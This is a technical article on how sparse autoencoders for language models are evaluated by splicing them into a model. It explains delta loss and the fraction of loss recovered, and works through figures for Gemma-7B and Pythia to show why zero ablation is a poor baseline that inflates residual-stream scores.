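# Fraction of Loss Recovered and the Choice of Ablation Baseline for Sparse Autoencoders

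## What is measured when a sparse autoencoder is spliced into a language model?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. An activation is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that the model computes as it turns input text into a prediction. The autoencoder rewrites that list as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and researchers hope each direction will correspond to something a person can recognize. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found directions in a one-layer model that responded almost only to Arabic script or to DNA sequences, whereas one ordinary neuron in the same model responded to citations, web requests and Korean text.

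A sparse autoencoder rewrites a language model's activations imperfectly. To find out whether the imperfection matters, researchers put the rewritten activation back into the model and measure how much worse the model predicts text. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) describes this rise in prediction error as the main measure of an autoencoder's quality. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still lists a version of the test among the usual ones.

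### Where the activations come from

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, called an embedding. A stack of layers then updates the vector at every position. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

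Neither module overwrites the vector. Each computes an output and adds it to what is already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the running total the name "residual stream" and described it as the channel through which all layers communicate. If one leaves out some rescaling steps, as Barez and colleagues do, the stream after layer ℓ is

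$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding, $a_k$ is the attention output of layer $k$ and $m_k$ is its MLP output.

The formula contains the three sites where researchers most often train autoencoders: the residual stream $h_\ell$, a single MLP output $m_\ell$, and a single attention output $a_\ell$. Bricken and colleagues instead used the MLP's 512 hidden neurons, and *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) used attention outputs just before the matrix that maps them back into the residual stream.

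### The autoencoder

The standard design has an encoder and a decoder. For an activation $x$,

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder subtracts a fixed vector $b_{\text{dec}}$, the decoder bias, from its input, multiplies by a matrix, adds a second fixed vector, and sets every negative result to zero (the ReLU). The resulting numbers, $f(x)$, are the latents. Each latent has its own direction, a unit-length column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent, adds up the results, and adds $b_{\text{dec}}$ back. If no latent is active, the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is therefore $b_{\text{dec}}$ rather than zero.

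The autoencoder has far more latents than the activation has numbers. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor et al., 2024) used 46,080 latents for the 768-dimensional residual stream of GPT-2 small. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) describes an autoencoder with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4 activations.

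With so many directions available, copying the activation would be easy if all of them could be active at once. Training therefore minimizes two things together:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero, and a larger λ strengthens this effect. Researchers care about the number of active latents and report its average per token as L0. But this count changes in jumps and gives training no useful gradient, so the loss uses the sum of the latents instead. Gao and colleagues avoid this substitution with TopK, which keeps the *k* largest latents and sets the rest to zero.

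Any measure of accuracy has to be reported with L0, the average number of active latents per token. An autoencoder with an L0 of 300 will usually reconstruct better than one with an L0 of 30, but a person then has ten times as many latents to interpret for each token.

### Loss, nats and perplexity

The test usually measures how well a model predicts text by its cross-entropy loss. The loss at each position is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, one half gives ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, and one in a hundred gives about 4.6 nats. The model's loss on a text is the average over the text's tokens.

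A toy example from Bricken and colleagues shows the effect of averaging the loss. Suppose four continuations, A, B, C and D, are equally common. One model predicts A with certainty whenever A comes next, and otherwise assigns equal probability to the other three. Its loss is 0 a quarter of the time and ln 3 (about 1.10) the rest of the time, which averages to 0.82 nats. A second model identifies only whether the answer is in the pair A and B or the pair C and D, and splits its probability evenly within that pair. Its loss is always ln 2 (about 0.69 nats), so it is the better predictor by this measure, even though it is never certain.

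Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. It can be read as the number of equally likely options that would leave a model just as unsure, which is about 2.3 for the first toy model and 2 for the second. A fixed increase in loss multiplies perplexity by a fixed factor, so an extra 0.1 nats always raises it by about 10.5 percent.

### The splice, step by step

Splicing an autoencoder into a model goes as follows.

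1. Run the language model on a text as far as the chosen site.
2. Pass the activation at each position through the encoder to get the latents.
3. Pass the latents through the decoder to get the reconstruction.
4. Put the reconstruction in the place of the original activation.
5. Run the remaining layers as usual, with the model's weights unchanged.
6. Record the loss at each token and average over a large body of text.

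The result is the spliced loss. Running the same text through the unmodified model gives the clean loss, and the spliced loss minus the clean loss is the delta loss, in nats per token. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) calls the same quantity "splice cost". Subtracting the clean loss is necessary because no model can predict text perfectly, so even a flawless autoencoder would leave the model with its clean loss.

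For example, Rajamanoharan and colleagues evaluated autoencoders for Google's Gemma-7B on over a million held-out tokens. The clean loss was 2.5426 nats, a perplexity of 12.7. Replacing the residual stream at layer 13 with a reconstruction built from an average of 29.5 active latents raised the loss to 2.9005 nats. The delta loss was therefore 0.36 nats, and perplexity rose by 43 percent, to 18.2.

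### Why squared error is not enough

Squared error, which training already computes, can't replace the splice because it treats every part of an activation alike, while later layers depend on some parts much more than on others. Suppose an activation is the pair (10, 1) and later layers use only the second number. Reconstructing it as (8, 1) gives a squared error of 4 but does no harm, while reconstructing it as (10, 0) gives a squared error of only 1 but erases the number that later layers use.

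Braun and colleagues trained ordinary autoencoders on GPT-2 small and trained others to make the spliced model's predictions match the original's, without training them to reconstruct the activation. At equal L0, the second group had less than 45 percent of the ordinary autoencoders' delta loss. To reach a delta loss of about 0.145 nats, an ordinary autoencoder needed 69 active latents per token, while one trained to match predictions needed 28. But the second group had much higher squared error, both at the splice site and at later layers.

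Karvonen got much of the same gain from a short final stage of training in which the autoencoder learned to match the model's predictions as well as its activations. This stage used 25 million tokens, compared with 250 million to 5 billion for a typical training run, and cut the delta loss by 20 to 50 percent. Several different small corrections produced similar gains, and combining them added little, which suggests that ordinary training leaves one common error that is simple to fix but that minimizing squared error does little to correct.

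Squared error can also look excellent when an autoencoder captures little beyond one dominant direction in the activations. Researchers often report squared error as the share of the activations' variance that the autoencoder explains. In the middle layers of many models, a few enormous values put most of that variance along a single direction. Delisle and Tan found that one direction held about 99.9 percent of the variance in Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, so an autoencoder that reproduced only this direction would explain about 99.9 percent. Their autoencoders explained 99.96 percent but missed a third of the variance outside that direction. When they handled the dominant direction separately and trained the autoencoder on what remained, the delta loss in affected models fell by as much as 44 percent at the same sparsity.

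Squared error is still useful for some comparisons. Gao and colleagues found that it tracks delta loss closely when L0 stays fixed and only the size of the autoencoder changes. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) split the reconstruction error in a larger Gemma model into a linear function of the activation and a remainder, and found that each part added to the loss roughly in proportion to its size. The relation breaks down between different kinds of autoencoder, which are what people want a score to compare. At the same squared error, Gao and colleagues' TopK design gave a lower loss than the alternatives.

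Splicing tests only the model's final predictions. Braun and colleagues point out that a reconstruction could produce the right predictions through different computations in the later layers, so they trained a third group of autoencoders that also had to match the original activations at those layers. The delta loss stayed about as low, so the gain did not depend on different computations there.

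### What is at stake at each site

A splice is much riskier at some sites than at others because the residual stream is a sum of the embedding and the outputs of all modules up to that point. Replacing an MLP output changes only one term, and later layers can still use the rest. If the splice replaces the residual stream itself, everything that earlier layers passed on at that position, including which token is there, reaches later layers only through the reconstruction. A later attention module can't recover the original from a neighboring position either, because the splice normally covers every position.

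The Gemma-7B results of Rajamanoharan and colleagues include three autoencoders at layer 13 with almost the same L0:

| Site at layer 13 | L0 | Spliced loss (nats) | Delta loss (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No splice | – | 2.5426 | 0 | 12.7 |
| Attention output | 22.6 | 2.5481 | 0.0055 | 12.8 |
| MLP output | 22.6 | 2.5664 | 0.0238 | 13.0 |
| Residual stream | 22.2 | 3.1849 | 0.6423 | 24.2 |

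The residual-stream splice increases the model's loss 27 times as much as the MLP splice and more than 100 times as much as the attention splice. Part of the gap is due to an unlucky training run, in which about three quarters of the residual-stream autoencoder's latents never became active. But the better residual-stream autoencoder described earlier, with 29.5 active latents, still increases the loss 15 times as much as the MLP splice.

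Deleting a single module's output tends to raise the loss only slightly, but at layer 27 of the same model, deleting the MLP output alone raises it from 2.54 to 26.1 nats.

### Why a bare figure is hard to judge

Gao and colleagues remark that raw loss numbers are hard to interpret on their own, because one would like to know how good an autoencoder is in an absolute sense. It is hard to say whether a delta loss of 0.36 nats is large, for example, because delta loss has a natural zero, at the clean loss, but no natural upper limit.

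It also depends on the text. A nat per token is not comparable across texts of different difficulty, or across models with different tokenizers. At one attention site in Gemma-7B, the spliced loss was even lower than the clean loss. Rajamanoharan and colleagues traced this to a mismatch between their text and the text Google trained the model on. Replacing the activation at that site with its average also lowered the loss.

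The delta loss is also hard to interpret without knowing how much the model depends on the site. Deleting the MLP output in the table raises the loss by only 0.045 nats, and replacing it with the autoencoder's reconstruction raises the loss by 0.024, so the autoencoder prevents less than half of the increase that deletion causes. A reader who saw only the 0.024, which is small next to 0.64, would think the reconstruction was near-perfect. The delta loss should therefore be divided by the increase in loss from removing the activation, and the fraction of loss recovered is computed from this ratio.

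## How is the fraction of loss recovered computed, and where does it come from?

The fraction of loss recovered compares the damage from splicing in a reconstruction with the damage from removing the activation altogether:

$$\text{fraction recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{spliced}} - L_{\text{clean}}}{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{clean}}}$$

The numerator is the delta loss. The baseline loss in the denominator is the model's cross-entropy when something meant to carry no information replaces the activation. Most papers use a vector of zeros, which is called zero ablation.

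At the MLP output of Gemma-7B's layer 13, the splice raises the loss by 0.024 nats and zero ablation raises it by 0.045. The ratio is 0.53, so the score is 1 − 0.53, or 47 percent.

Writing the 1 as a fraction with the same denominator makes the clean loss cancel from the numerator:

$$\frac{(L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{clean}}) - (L_{\text{spliced}} - L_{\text{clean}})}{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{clean}}} = \frac{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{spliced}}}{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{clean}}}$$

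This form shows why the loss is called "recovered". Zero ablation raises the loss from its clean value to the baseline, and the reconstruction brings it part of the way back. In the Gemma example, the reconstruction recovers 0.021 of the 0.045 nats that ablation added, or 47 percent.

The fraction is computed from losses averaged over the whole text. Averaging per-token ratios would not work because, at some tokens, removing the activation barely changes the loss or even lowers it, making the denominator close to zero or negative.

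### Scores of 0 and 1, and beyond

A score of 1 means the spliced model predicts the text as well, on average, as the untouched one, and a score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than the baseline. With zero ablation, an autoencoder that always output the zero vector would score exactly 0. A real autoencoder with no active latents can score differently because it still outputs its decoder bias.

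The score can fall outside the range between these two values. It is negative whenever the reconstruction raises the loss more than the baseline does, and this does happen. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, Mendoza-Smith (2026) trained autoencoders on the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small open model with six layers. The clean loss was 3.44 nats, and zero ablation after the last layer raised it to 8.75. A standard autoencoder with 64 active latents scored −0.55 there, which implies a spliced loss of about 11.7 nats, worse than zero ablation. Mendoza-Smith suggests that the last layer's output is hard to reconstruct without disrupting the final conversion into probabilities, and left this layer out of the paper's main comparison.

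The score exceeds 1 when the spliced loss is lower than the clean loss, as it was at one attention site in Gemma-7B. But if removing the activation lowers the loss, the denominator is negative, so the score instead exceeds 1 when the reconstruction harms the model and falls below 1 when it helps. If removing the activation makes almost no difference, the denominator is close to zero, and a slightly different evaluation text can change the score a lot.

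### A percentage for testing explanations

The calculation predates its use on sparse autoencoders. In 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, published *Causal scrubbing*, a method for testing an explanation of how a model reaches its answers. The explanation lists what information each part of the model passes on. If the list is right, the model should predict about as well as before when researchers replace a part's activation with one from any other input that agrees on that information. If the explanation treats a part as unimportant, an activation from any random input should work. The researchers make all these replacements, measure the loss of the "scrubbed" model, and report a "% loss recovered".

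Instead of ablating anything, Redwood shuffled the correct answers among the inputs, so that the model's prediction for one input was graded against the answer to another. They called the result the randomized loss. It corresponds to the explanation that the model's inputs and outputs are unrelated. Redwood chose this baseline because they wanted to explain why the model makes the guesses it does. But *Causal scrubbing* notes that the randomized loss is higher than the loss of a calibrated guess made with no information. This is because the model stays just as confident when its predictions are graded against the wrong answers, while a calibrated guesser with no information would hedge.

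*Causal scrubbing* also warns that the percentage can be negative or exceed 100, and that it is "not very meaningful as a fraction". It presents the number as an aid for comparing losses. An explanation that scores closer to 100 percent gives predictions more consistent with the model's, but a score of 80 percent does not mean that 80 percent of anything has been explained.

The percentage can be very misleading, as one of Redwood's own experiments shows. Redwood trained a three-layer transformer to classify strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The model was almost perfect on random strings, with a loss of 0.0003 nats. When the answers were shuffled, the loss was 4.30 nats. Only 26 percent of the strings were balanced, so a shuffled answer still agreed with the model's prediction 61 percent of the time. The other 39 percent must account for nearly all of the loss, at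 about 11 nats each, which is the loss from giving the correct answer a probability of roughly 1 in 60,000.

In Redwood's explanation, the model runs two tests. Some attention heads check that the string starts with an open parenthesis and has equal numbers of open and close parentheses, and another head checks that no parenthesis closes before its partner opens. The most complete version of this explanation scored 72 percent, with a loss of 1.22 nats.

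A co-author later pointed out in a comment that this loss was worse than that of a constant guess. Ignoring the string and always giving a 26 percent chance of "balanced" yields a loss of 0.573 nats, less than half as much. On Redwood's scale, that guess would score 87 percent, higher than two partial explanations of a single attention head, which scored 77 and 84 percent.

The author still considered the 72 percent result informative. The model's predictions are very confident and remain so after scrubbing, so each mistake adds many nats to the loss even if the scrubbed model's outputs still separate balanced from unbalanced strings fairly well. The author expected that a simple rescaling of those outputs, fitted to minimize the loss, would do much better than the constant guess, and agreed that the original write-up should have included the comparison. Another commenter replied that nobody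 else should be expected to care about worse-than-constant results without extensive justification.

The reply is a reasonable defense of the explanation, which may well describe much of what the model does, but it does not justify the percentage. The baseline was so poor that a guess made without looking at the input would have scored 87% on the same scale.

### From explanations to autoencoders

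Bricken and colleagues used the same calculation in 2023 to estimate how much of an MLP layer their autoencoders captured. They said this was the question they were least able to answer. They spliced the autoencoders' reconstructions in at the 512 MLP neurons of their one-layer model and set those neurons to zero for the baseline.

In that setting a score of 0 has a fairly clear meaning. The embedding and the attention module still work when the MLP neurons are set to zero, so the baseline is a working but weaker language model, and the gap between its loss and the clean loss measures how much the MLP improves the model's predictions. A/1, the run the researchers studied most closely, had 4,096 latents. Splicing it in raised the loss by 21 percent as much as zero ablation did, for a score of 79 percent. A much larger autoencoder, A/5, had 131,072 latents and scored 94.5 percent.

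Bricken and colleagues told readers to take these numbers with "a significant grain of salt". Their main worry was that there may be a long tail of latents, so that each further gain in the score takes more latents than the last. Their two results are consistent with this. A/5 has 32 times as many latents as A/1 but cut the unrecovered share only by a factor of about four, from 21 percent to 5.5. If that rate held, every further halving would take about six times as many latents. Going from 94.5 to 97 percent could then require a dictionary of several hundred thousand latents, for a model with only 512 neurons.

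Bricken and colleagues also doubted that all their latents were interpretable. The score doesn't measure interpretability because it depends only on the reconstruction, so an autoencoder whose latents made no sense to anyone could score just as well. The 79 percent is therefore not the share of the MLP that people understand. They proposed a stricter test but did not run it. A language model would predict each latent's activation from a written explanation of that latent, and the predictions would replace the real activations. They estimated that doing this naively for 100,000 latents on one text of 4,096 tokens would cost between $12,500 and $25,000.

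They argued that the 79 percent measures something real, because switching off individual latents, such as the one for Arabic script, made the model's predictions worse on the text where each latent should matter.

### How the score became standard

Rajamanoharan and colleagues took the metric from Bricken and colleagues in 2024 and wrote it as an equation. They let CE(φ) stand for the model's average loss when a function φ acts on the activation at the chosen site:

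$$1 - \frac{CE(\text{autoencoder}) - CE(\text{identity})}{CE(\text{zero}) - CE(\text{identity})}$$

The identity function returns the activation unchanged, and the zero function returns zeros for any input. All three losses therefore come from the same procedure with a different function applied to the activation, and the same definition works at any site.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues began with the MLP neurons of a one-layer model, for a close comparison with the 2023 work. They then tested MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream at five layers of Pythia-2.8B and four layers of Gemma-7B. The formula stayed the same, but a score of 0 has a different meaning at the residual stream. Setting an MLP or attention output to zero removes one component, whereas setting the residual stream to zero erases everything the earlier layers computed, so the baseline loss can be higher.

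This mattered less for the paper's purpose, which was to test whether a new autoencoder design reconstructs activations better than the old one at the same L0. Two autoencoders at the same site share a clean loss and a baseline loss, so as long as removing the activation raises the loss, the one with the lower spliced loss gets the higher score. It becomes a problem when a reader treats the score as a measure of how good either autoencoder is on its own.

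A year later, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) included the score in *SAEBench*, a public benchmark that applies eight measures of autoencoder quality to more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs. They use "loss recovered", with zero ablation as the baseline, to measure whether a reconstruction preserves the model's behavior. They trained the autoencoders on the residual stream in the middle of two models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, so the benchmark uses the zero baseline at the site where zero ablation does the most damage.

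Karvonen and colleagues consider a good trade-off between sparsity and accuracy necessary but not sufficient, so they did not judge autoencoders by this score alone. In their extreme example, an autoencoder with infinitely many latents could have one for every possible activation. It would reconstruct perfectly with an L0 of 1 but explain nothing. Their results show a milder version of the problem, in which the Matryoshka autoencoder did slightly worse than other designs on the usual measures of accuracy but was much better at keeping separate concepts in separate latents.

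Papers from 2026 still use the zero-ablation form. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, follow the SAEBench protocol at the same layers of the same two models. They tie each latent's encoder weights to its decoder direction and report that this raises "recovered cross-entropy" at matched sparsity. Mendoza-Smith uses the same formula for autoencoders with far fewer decoder weights. Delisle and Tan instead report the increase in loss directly, for example 0.081 nats for a standard autoencoder on GPT-2.

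Mendoza-Smith also reports the clean and baseline losses, which many readers will want, because they make it possible to turn a score back into nats:

$$\text{delta loss} = (1 - \text{score}) \times (L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{clean}})$$

After layer 1 of Pythia-70M, the standard autoencoder scored 0.938 and the gap between baseline and clean loss was 5.49 nats, so splicing it in raised the loss by about 0.34 nats. After layer 3, the standard autoencoder scored higher, at 0.947, but the gap was 9.29 nats, so splicing it in raised the loss more, by about 0.49 nats.

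### Similar names, different formulas

A reader who meets a "recovered" score in a paper can't assume that it is this one. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a research log from February 2026, reports a score named CE_rec, which is almost the abbreviation that Mendoza-Smith uses for the zero-ablation score. But the log divides the delta loss by the clean loss:

$$CE_{rec} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{spliced}} - L_{\text{clean}}}{L_{\text{clean}}} = 2 - \frac{L_{\text{spliced}}}{L_{\text{clean}}}$$

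This is what the usual formula gives when the baseline loss is set to twice the clean loss. No ablation is involved, and a score of 0 means that the splice doubled the loss. The log includes an explicit statement of this and a warning against comparing its numbers with those of other papers without converting them. According to the log, the score also depends on how well each model predicts text before the splice, which complicates comparisons between models.

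All the scores below have the delta loss as their numerator and differ in what they divide it by.

| Name | Used by | Delta loss divided by | A score of 0 means |
|---|---|---|---|
| % loss recovered | *Causal scrubbing* | Randomized loss minus clean loss | As bad as answers shuffled among inputs |
| Loss recovered | Rajamanoharan and colleagues; Karvonen and colleagues | Zero-ablation loss minus clean loss | As bad as a vector of zeros |
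| Recovered cross-entropy | Brzozowski and Chung | Zero-ablation loss minus clean loss | As bad as a vector of zeros |
| CE rec | Mendoza-Smith | Zero-ablation loss minus clean loss | As bad as a vector of zeros |
| CE_rec | *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* | Clean loss | Twice the clean loss |

The difference between the formulas can make similar autoencoders appear to perform very differently. The log and Mendoza-Smith both give scores for autoencoders with 64 active latents after layer 3 of Pythia-70M. The log's autoencoder scores 0.836 and Mendoza-Smith's scores 0.947. Converting the log's score to Mendoza-Smith's formula means multiplying its shortfall from 1 by the clean loss and dividing by the gap between baseline and clean loss. With Mendoza-Smith's losses for that layer, the shortfall of 0.164 becomes 0.164 × 3.44 / 9.29, or about 0.06, so the log's autoencoder scores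 0.94. The conversion is approximate because the evaluation texts were not identical, but the formula accounts for nearly all of the difference between the original scores.

A reported percentage can also be the ratio of two loss-recovered scores. Mendoza-Smith's headline result is that a heavily compressed autoencoder for the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B retains 84 percent of the loss recovered by a full-sized one, which is the ratio of their scores, 0.828 and 0.983. At the layer where these were measured, the clean loss is 2.29 nats and zero ablation raises it to 15.98. The delta loss is therefore about 0.23 nats for the full-sized autoencoder and about 2.35 nats, ten times as much, for the compressed one.

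## Why do residual-stream autoencoders score near 99 percent against zero ablation?

Suppose a model has a clean loss of 2 nats. Splicing an autoencoder into its residual stream raises the loss to 3, and replacing the residual stream with zeros raises it to 13. The delta loss is 1 nat and the gap between baseline and clean loss is 11 nats, so the fraction of loss recovered is 1 − 1/11, or 91 percent. The score is this high even though the extra nat multiplies perplexity by 2.7, from 7.4 to 20.1.

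The score is high because zero ablation raises the loss so much. With the autoencoder increasing the loss by the same amount, it would have scored 67 percent if zero ablation had raised the loss only to 5, and 96 percent if zero ablation had raised it to 30.

Each percentage point of the score equals one hundredth of the gap between baseline and clean loss, so a point is 0.11 nats when the gap is 11 nats and 0.28 nats when the gap is 28 nats. If the gap is large enough, any reconstruction that leaves the model able to predict text at all will score close to 100 percent.

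The gap is usually largest at the residual stream, where zero ablation erases everything the earlier layers computed. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 autoencoders on the layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. They found that splicing an autoencoder into the residual stream consistently raised the loss more than splicing one into MLP or attention outputs, although the autoencoders explained roughly the same share of variance at all three sites.

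Both parts of the fraction are therefore larger at the residual stream, but the denominator grows much more. At layer 13 of the older Gemma-7B, with about 22 active latents in each autoencoder, the residual-stream splice raises the loss 27 times as much as the MLP splice. Zero ablation of the residual stream raises the loss about 615 times as much as zero ablation of the MLP output. The residual-stream splice therefore scores 97.7 percent and the MLP splice 47 percent, even though the residual-stream splice raises the loss more.

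Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues call zero ablation "arguably too poor a baseline" in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the published version of the paper that gives the score as an equation. They attribute the high scores of their residual-stream autoencoders to the size of the denominator.

### What 99 percent means at each layer of Gemma-7B

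The tables in the preprint of the same paper list the clean, spliced and zero-ablation losses for every autoencoder, so a reader can convert each score back into nats. The figures below follow from the clean loss of 2.5426 nats and the zero-ablation loss at each layer.

| Residual stream after layer | Zero-ablation loss (nats) | Gap to clean loss (nats) | Delta loss at a score of 99% (nats) | Rise in perplexity at a score of 99% | Score if perplexity doubles |
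|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16.1549 | 13.61 | 0.136 | 15% | 94.9% |
| 13 | 30.3588 | 27.82 | 0.278 | 32% | 97.5% |
| 20 | 19.5891 | 17.05 | 0.170 | 19% | 95.9% |
| 27 | 12.4534 | 9.91 | 0.099 | 10% | 93.0% |

A score of 99 percent can therefore mean a 10 percent rise in perplexity at one layer and a 32 percent rise at another. Even a splice that seriously damages the model by doubling its perplexity would score at least 93 percent at all four layers.

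The real autoencoders follow this pattern. The one described earlier, which raised perplexity by 43 percent at layer 13 with 29.5 active latents, scores 98.7 percent. The nine autoencoders of the standard design that Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained at that layer score between 96.8 and 98.7 percent. The lowest-scoring one multiplies the model's perplexity by 2.5.

The new "gated" design does better. It uses one calculation to determine which latents are active and another to estimate how strongly. The sparsest gated autoencoder at layer 13 averages 5.4 active latents. Splicing it into the model gives a loss of 3.0149 nats, which is a score of 98.3 percent, but perplexity rises from 12.7 to 20.4, an increase of about 60 percent.

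The autoencoder can score 98.3 percent and still leave perplexity 1.6 times as high as the original model's because the score is computed from loss, and loss is the logarithm of perplexity. Zero ablation at layer 13 raises perplexity from 12.7 to about 15 trillion, a factor of more than a trillion. The score measures how much of that increase the reconstruction reverses on a logarithmic scale, where the remaining 1.7 percent is still a factor of 1.6.

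### Small differences in score, large differences in loss

A large denominator also squeezes good and mediocre autoencoders into a narrow range of scores. The preprint's tables list 32 gated autoencoders for the residual stream at layers 6, 13 and 20. All score above 95 percent, and 25 score above 98 percent, but the rise in perplexity ranges from less than 1 percent for the best to 93 percent for the worst. For comparison, the largest autoencoder that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 scores 98.2 percent on the same kind of scale.

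Five of the gated autoencoders at layer 13 show how the squeezing works at a single site:

| L0 | Spliced loss (nats) | Delta loss (nats) | Rise in perplexity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 | 3.0149 | 0.472 | 60% | 98.30% |
| 13.1 | 2.7514 | 0.209 | 23% | 99.25% |
| 31.8 | 2.6483 | 0.106 | 11% | 99.62% |
| 62.6 | 2.6083 | 0.066 | 7% | 99.76% |
| 146.1 | 2.5788 | 0.036 | 4% | 99.87% |

The autoencoders with 5.4 and 62.6 active latents score 98.30 and 99.76 percent, less than one and a half points apart, but the first raises the loss by 0.472 nats and the second by 0.066, about a seventh as much. Going from 31.8 to 62.6 active latents cuts the added loss by 38 percent but improves the score by only 0.14 points, which makes the gain look small for doubling the number of latents a person has to interpret.

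Rounding makes this worse. At layer 13, a score that rounds to 99 percent can come from any delta loss between 0.14 and 0.42 nats, which is a 15 to 52 percent rise in perplexity. With any smaller delta loss, the score rounds to 100 percent. More decimal places would recover some of the lost detail by letting readers compare how far scores fall short of 100 percent. The two autoencoders above fall short by 1.70 and 0.24 points, which are in the same ratio as their delta losses.

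Scores are directly comparable only between autoencoders at the same site. Across layers, the gap between the original and zero-ablated loss varies, and a larger gap can give a higher score to an autoencoder that does more damage. In Pythia-2.8B, zero ablation raises the loss from 1.97 to 27.87 nats after layer 28 but only to 10.46 after layer 20. A standard autoencoder with 21 active latents after layer 28 multiplies perplexity by 3.6 and scores 95 percent, while one with 13.6 active latents after layer 20 multiplies it by only 3.2 but scores 86 percent.

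A bad enough reconstruction can score low even when the gap is large. At layer 27 of Gemma-7B, the standard autoencoders score between 39 and 62 percent. Only 1 to 3 percent of their latents ever become active, and the lowest-scoring one raises the loss by 6.0 nats. The best gated autoencoder there scores 90.3 percent and multiplies perplexity by 2.6. These scores are low partly because layer 27 has the smallest gap of the four. With a gap as large as layer 13's, the same increases in loss would have given 78 percent for the lowest-scoring standard autoencoder and 96.5 percent for the best gated one.

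### Worse than a uniform guess

We can judge a baseline loss of 30 nats by comparing it with the loss from a uniform guess, which uses no knowledge of language. If the vocabulary has V tokens, a uniform guess gives each one a probability of 1/V, so the loss is always ln V.

Google DeepMind's Gemma Team reports a vocabulary of 256,128 tokens in the model's technical report, *Gemma* (2024). A uniform guess over that vocabulary has a loss of ln(256,128) = 12.4534 nats, which matches the zero-ablation loss at layer 27 to four decimal places. At the other three layers, the zero-ablated model does worse than a uniform guess, by 3.7 nats at layer 6, 17.9 at layer 13 and 7.1 at layer 20.

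A uniform guess gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 256,000. The zero-ablated model's loss of 30.36 nats corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 15 trillion. A model can do worse than a uniform guess only by being confident about the wrong tokens. So although the zero-ablated model has lost its information about the text, it still makes confident predictions when it should spread probability across many tokens. The shuffled answers used as a baseline in *Causal scrubbing* had the same defect.

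This changes what a score of 0 means. An autoencoder so poor that the spliced model guesses uniformly for every token would score 0 at layer 27, as it should, but 27 percent at layer 6, 42 percent at layer 20 and 64 percent at layer 13. At layer 13, almost two thirds of the scale covers performance worse than uniform guessing, which ignores the text.

The increase in loss from zero ablation does not measure how much information a layer carries. Zeroing the residual stream after layer 6 or after layer 13 erases what the model has computed from the text so far. The loss is 14 nats higher after zeroing at layer 13 because the remaining layers turn the zeroed input into a more confident wrong prediction.

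Using the uniform guess as the baseline would remove this defect but leave most of the problem. The gap at layer 13 would shrink from 27.8 to 9.9 nats, and the autoencoder that raises perplexity by 60 percent would still score 95.2 percent, down from 98.3. A uniform guess over a quarter of a million tokens is such a poor language model that any model able to write coherent sentences will look close to perfect in comparison.

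### Why zeros should give a uniform guess

If the numbering starts at 0, layer 27 is the last of Gemma-7B's 28 layers, which explains the match there. After that layer, the model only normalizes the vector and converts it into probabilities. Gemma's normalization, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its typical size and multiplies each entry by a learned weight, so a zero vector stays zero. (A tiny constant in the divisor prevents division by zero.) The model then scores each token in the vocabulary by taking the dot product of the result and that token's embedding. Every token scores 0, so all tokens get equal probability.

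Setting the residual stream to zero at every position in an earlier layer should have the same effect if the model has no bias terms, which are constants that some networks add after multiplying by a matrix.

1. RMSNorm turns the zeros into zeros.
2. The attention module multiplies its input by three matrices to get queries, keys and values. Queries and keys determine how much each position draws from the others, and values are what it draws. All of them are zero. Gemma marks a token's position by rotating its query and key, and a rotated zero vector is still zero.
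3. Each position therefore takes an average of zero values, and the attention output is zero.
4. The MLP makes two transformed copies of its input, passes one through a curve that is zero at zero, and multiplies the two copies together. The product is zero, and so is the MLP output.
5. The layer adds these outputs to the residual stream, which is still zero when it reaches the next layer.

After the last layer, the stream is still zero, so the model assigns equal probability to every token. Zero ablation at any layer should therefore give a loss of 12.4534 nats.

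The argument depends on Gemma-7B having no biases, which the dimensions and parameter counts in *Gemma* confirm. Each layer has 50,331,648 parameters in its attention matrices, 226,492,416 in its MLP matrices, and 6,144 in its two RMSNorm weight vectors. Over 28 layers, plus a final RMSNorm vector of 3,072 parameters, the total is 7,751,248,896. This is exactly the non-embedding parameter count that the Gemma Team reports, so the model has no bias vectors.

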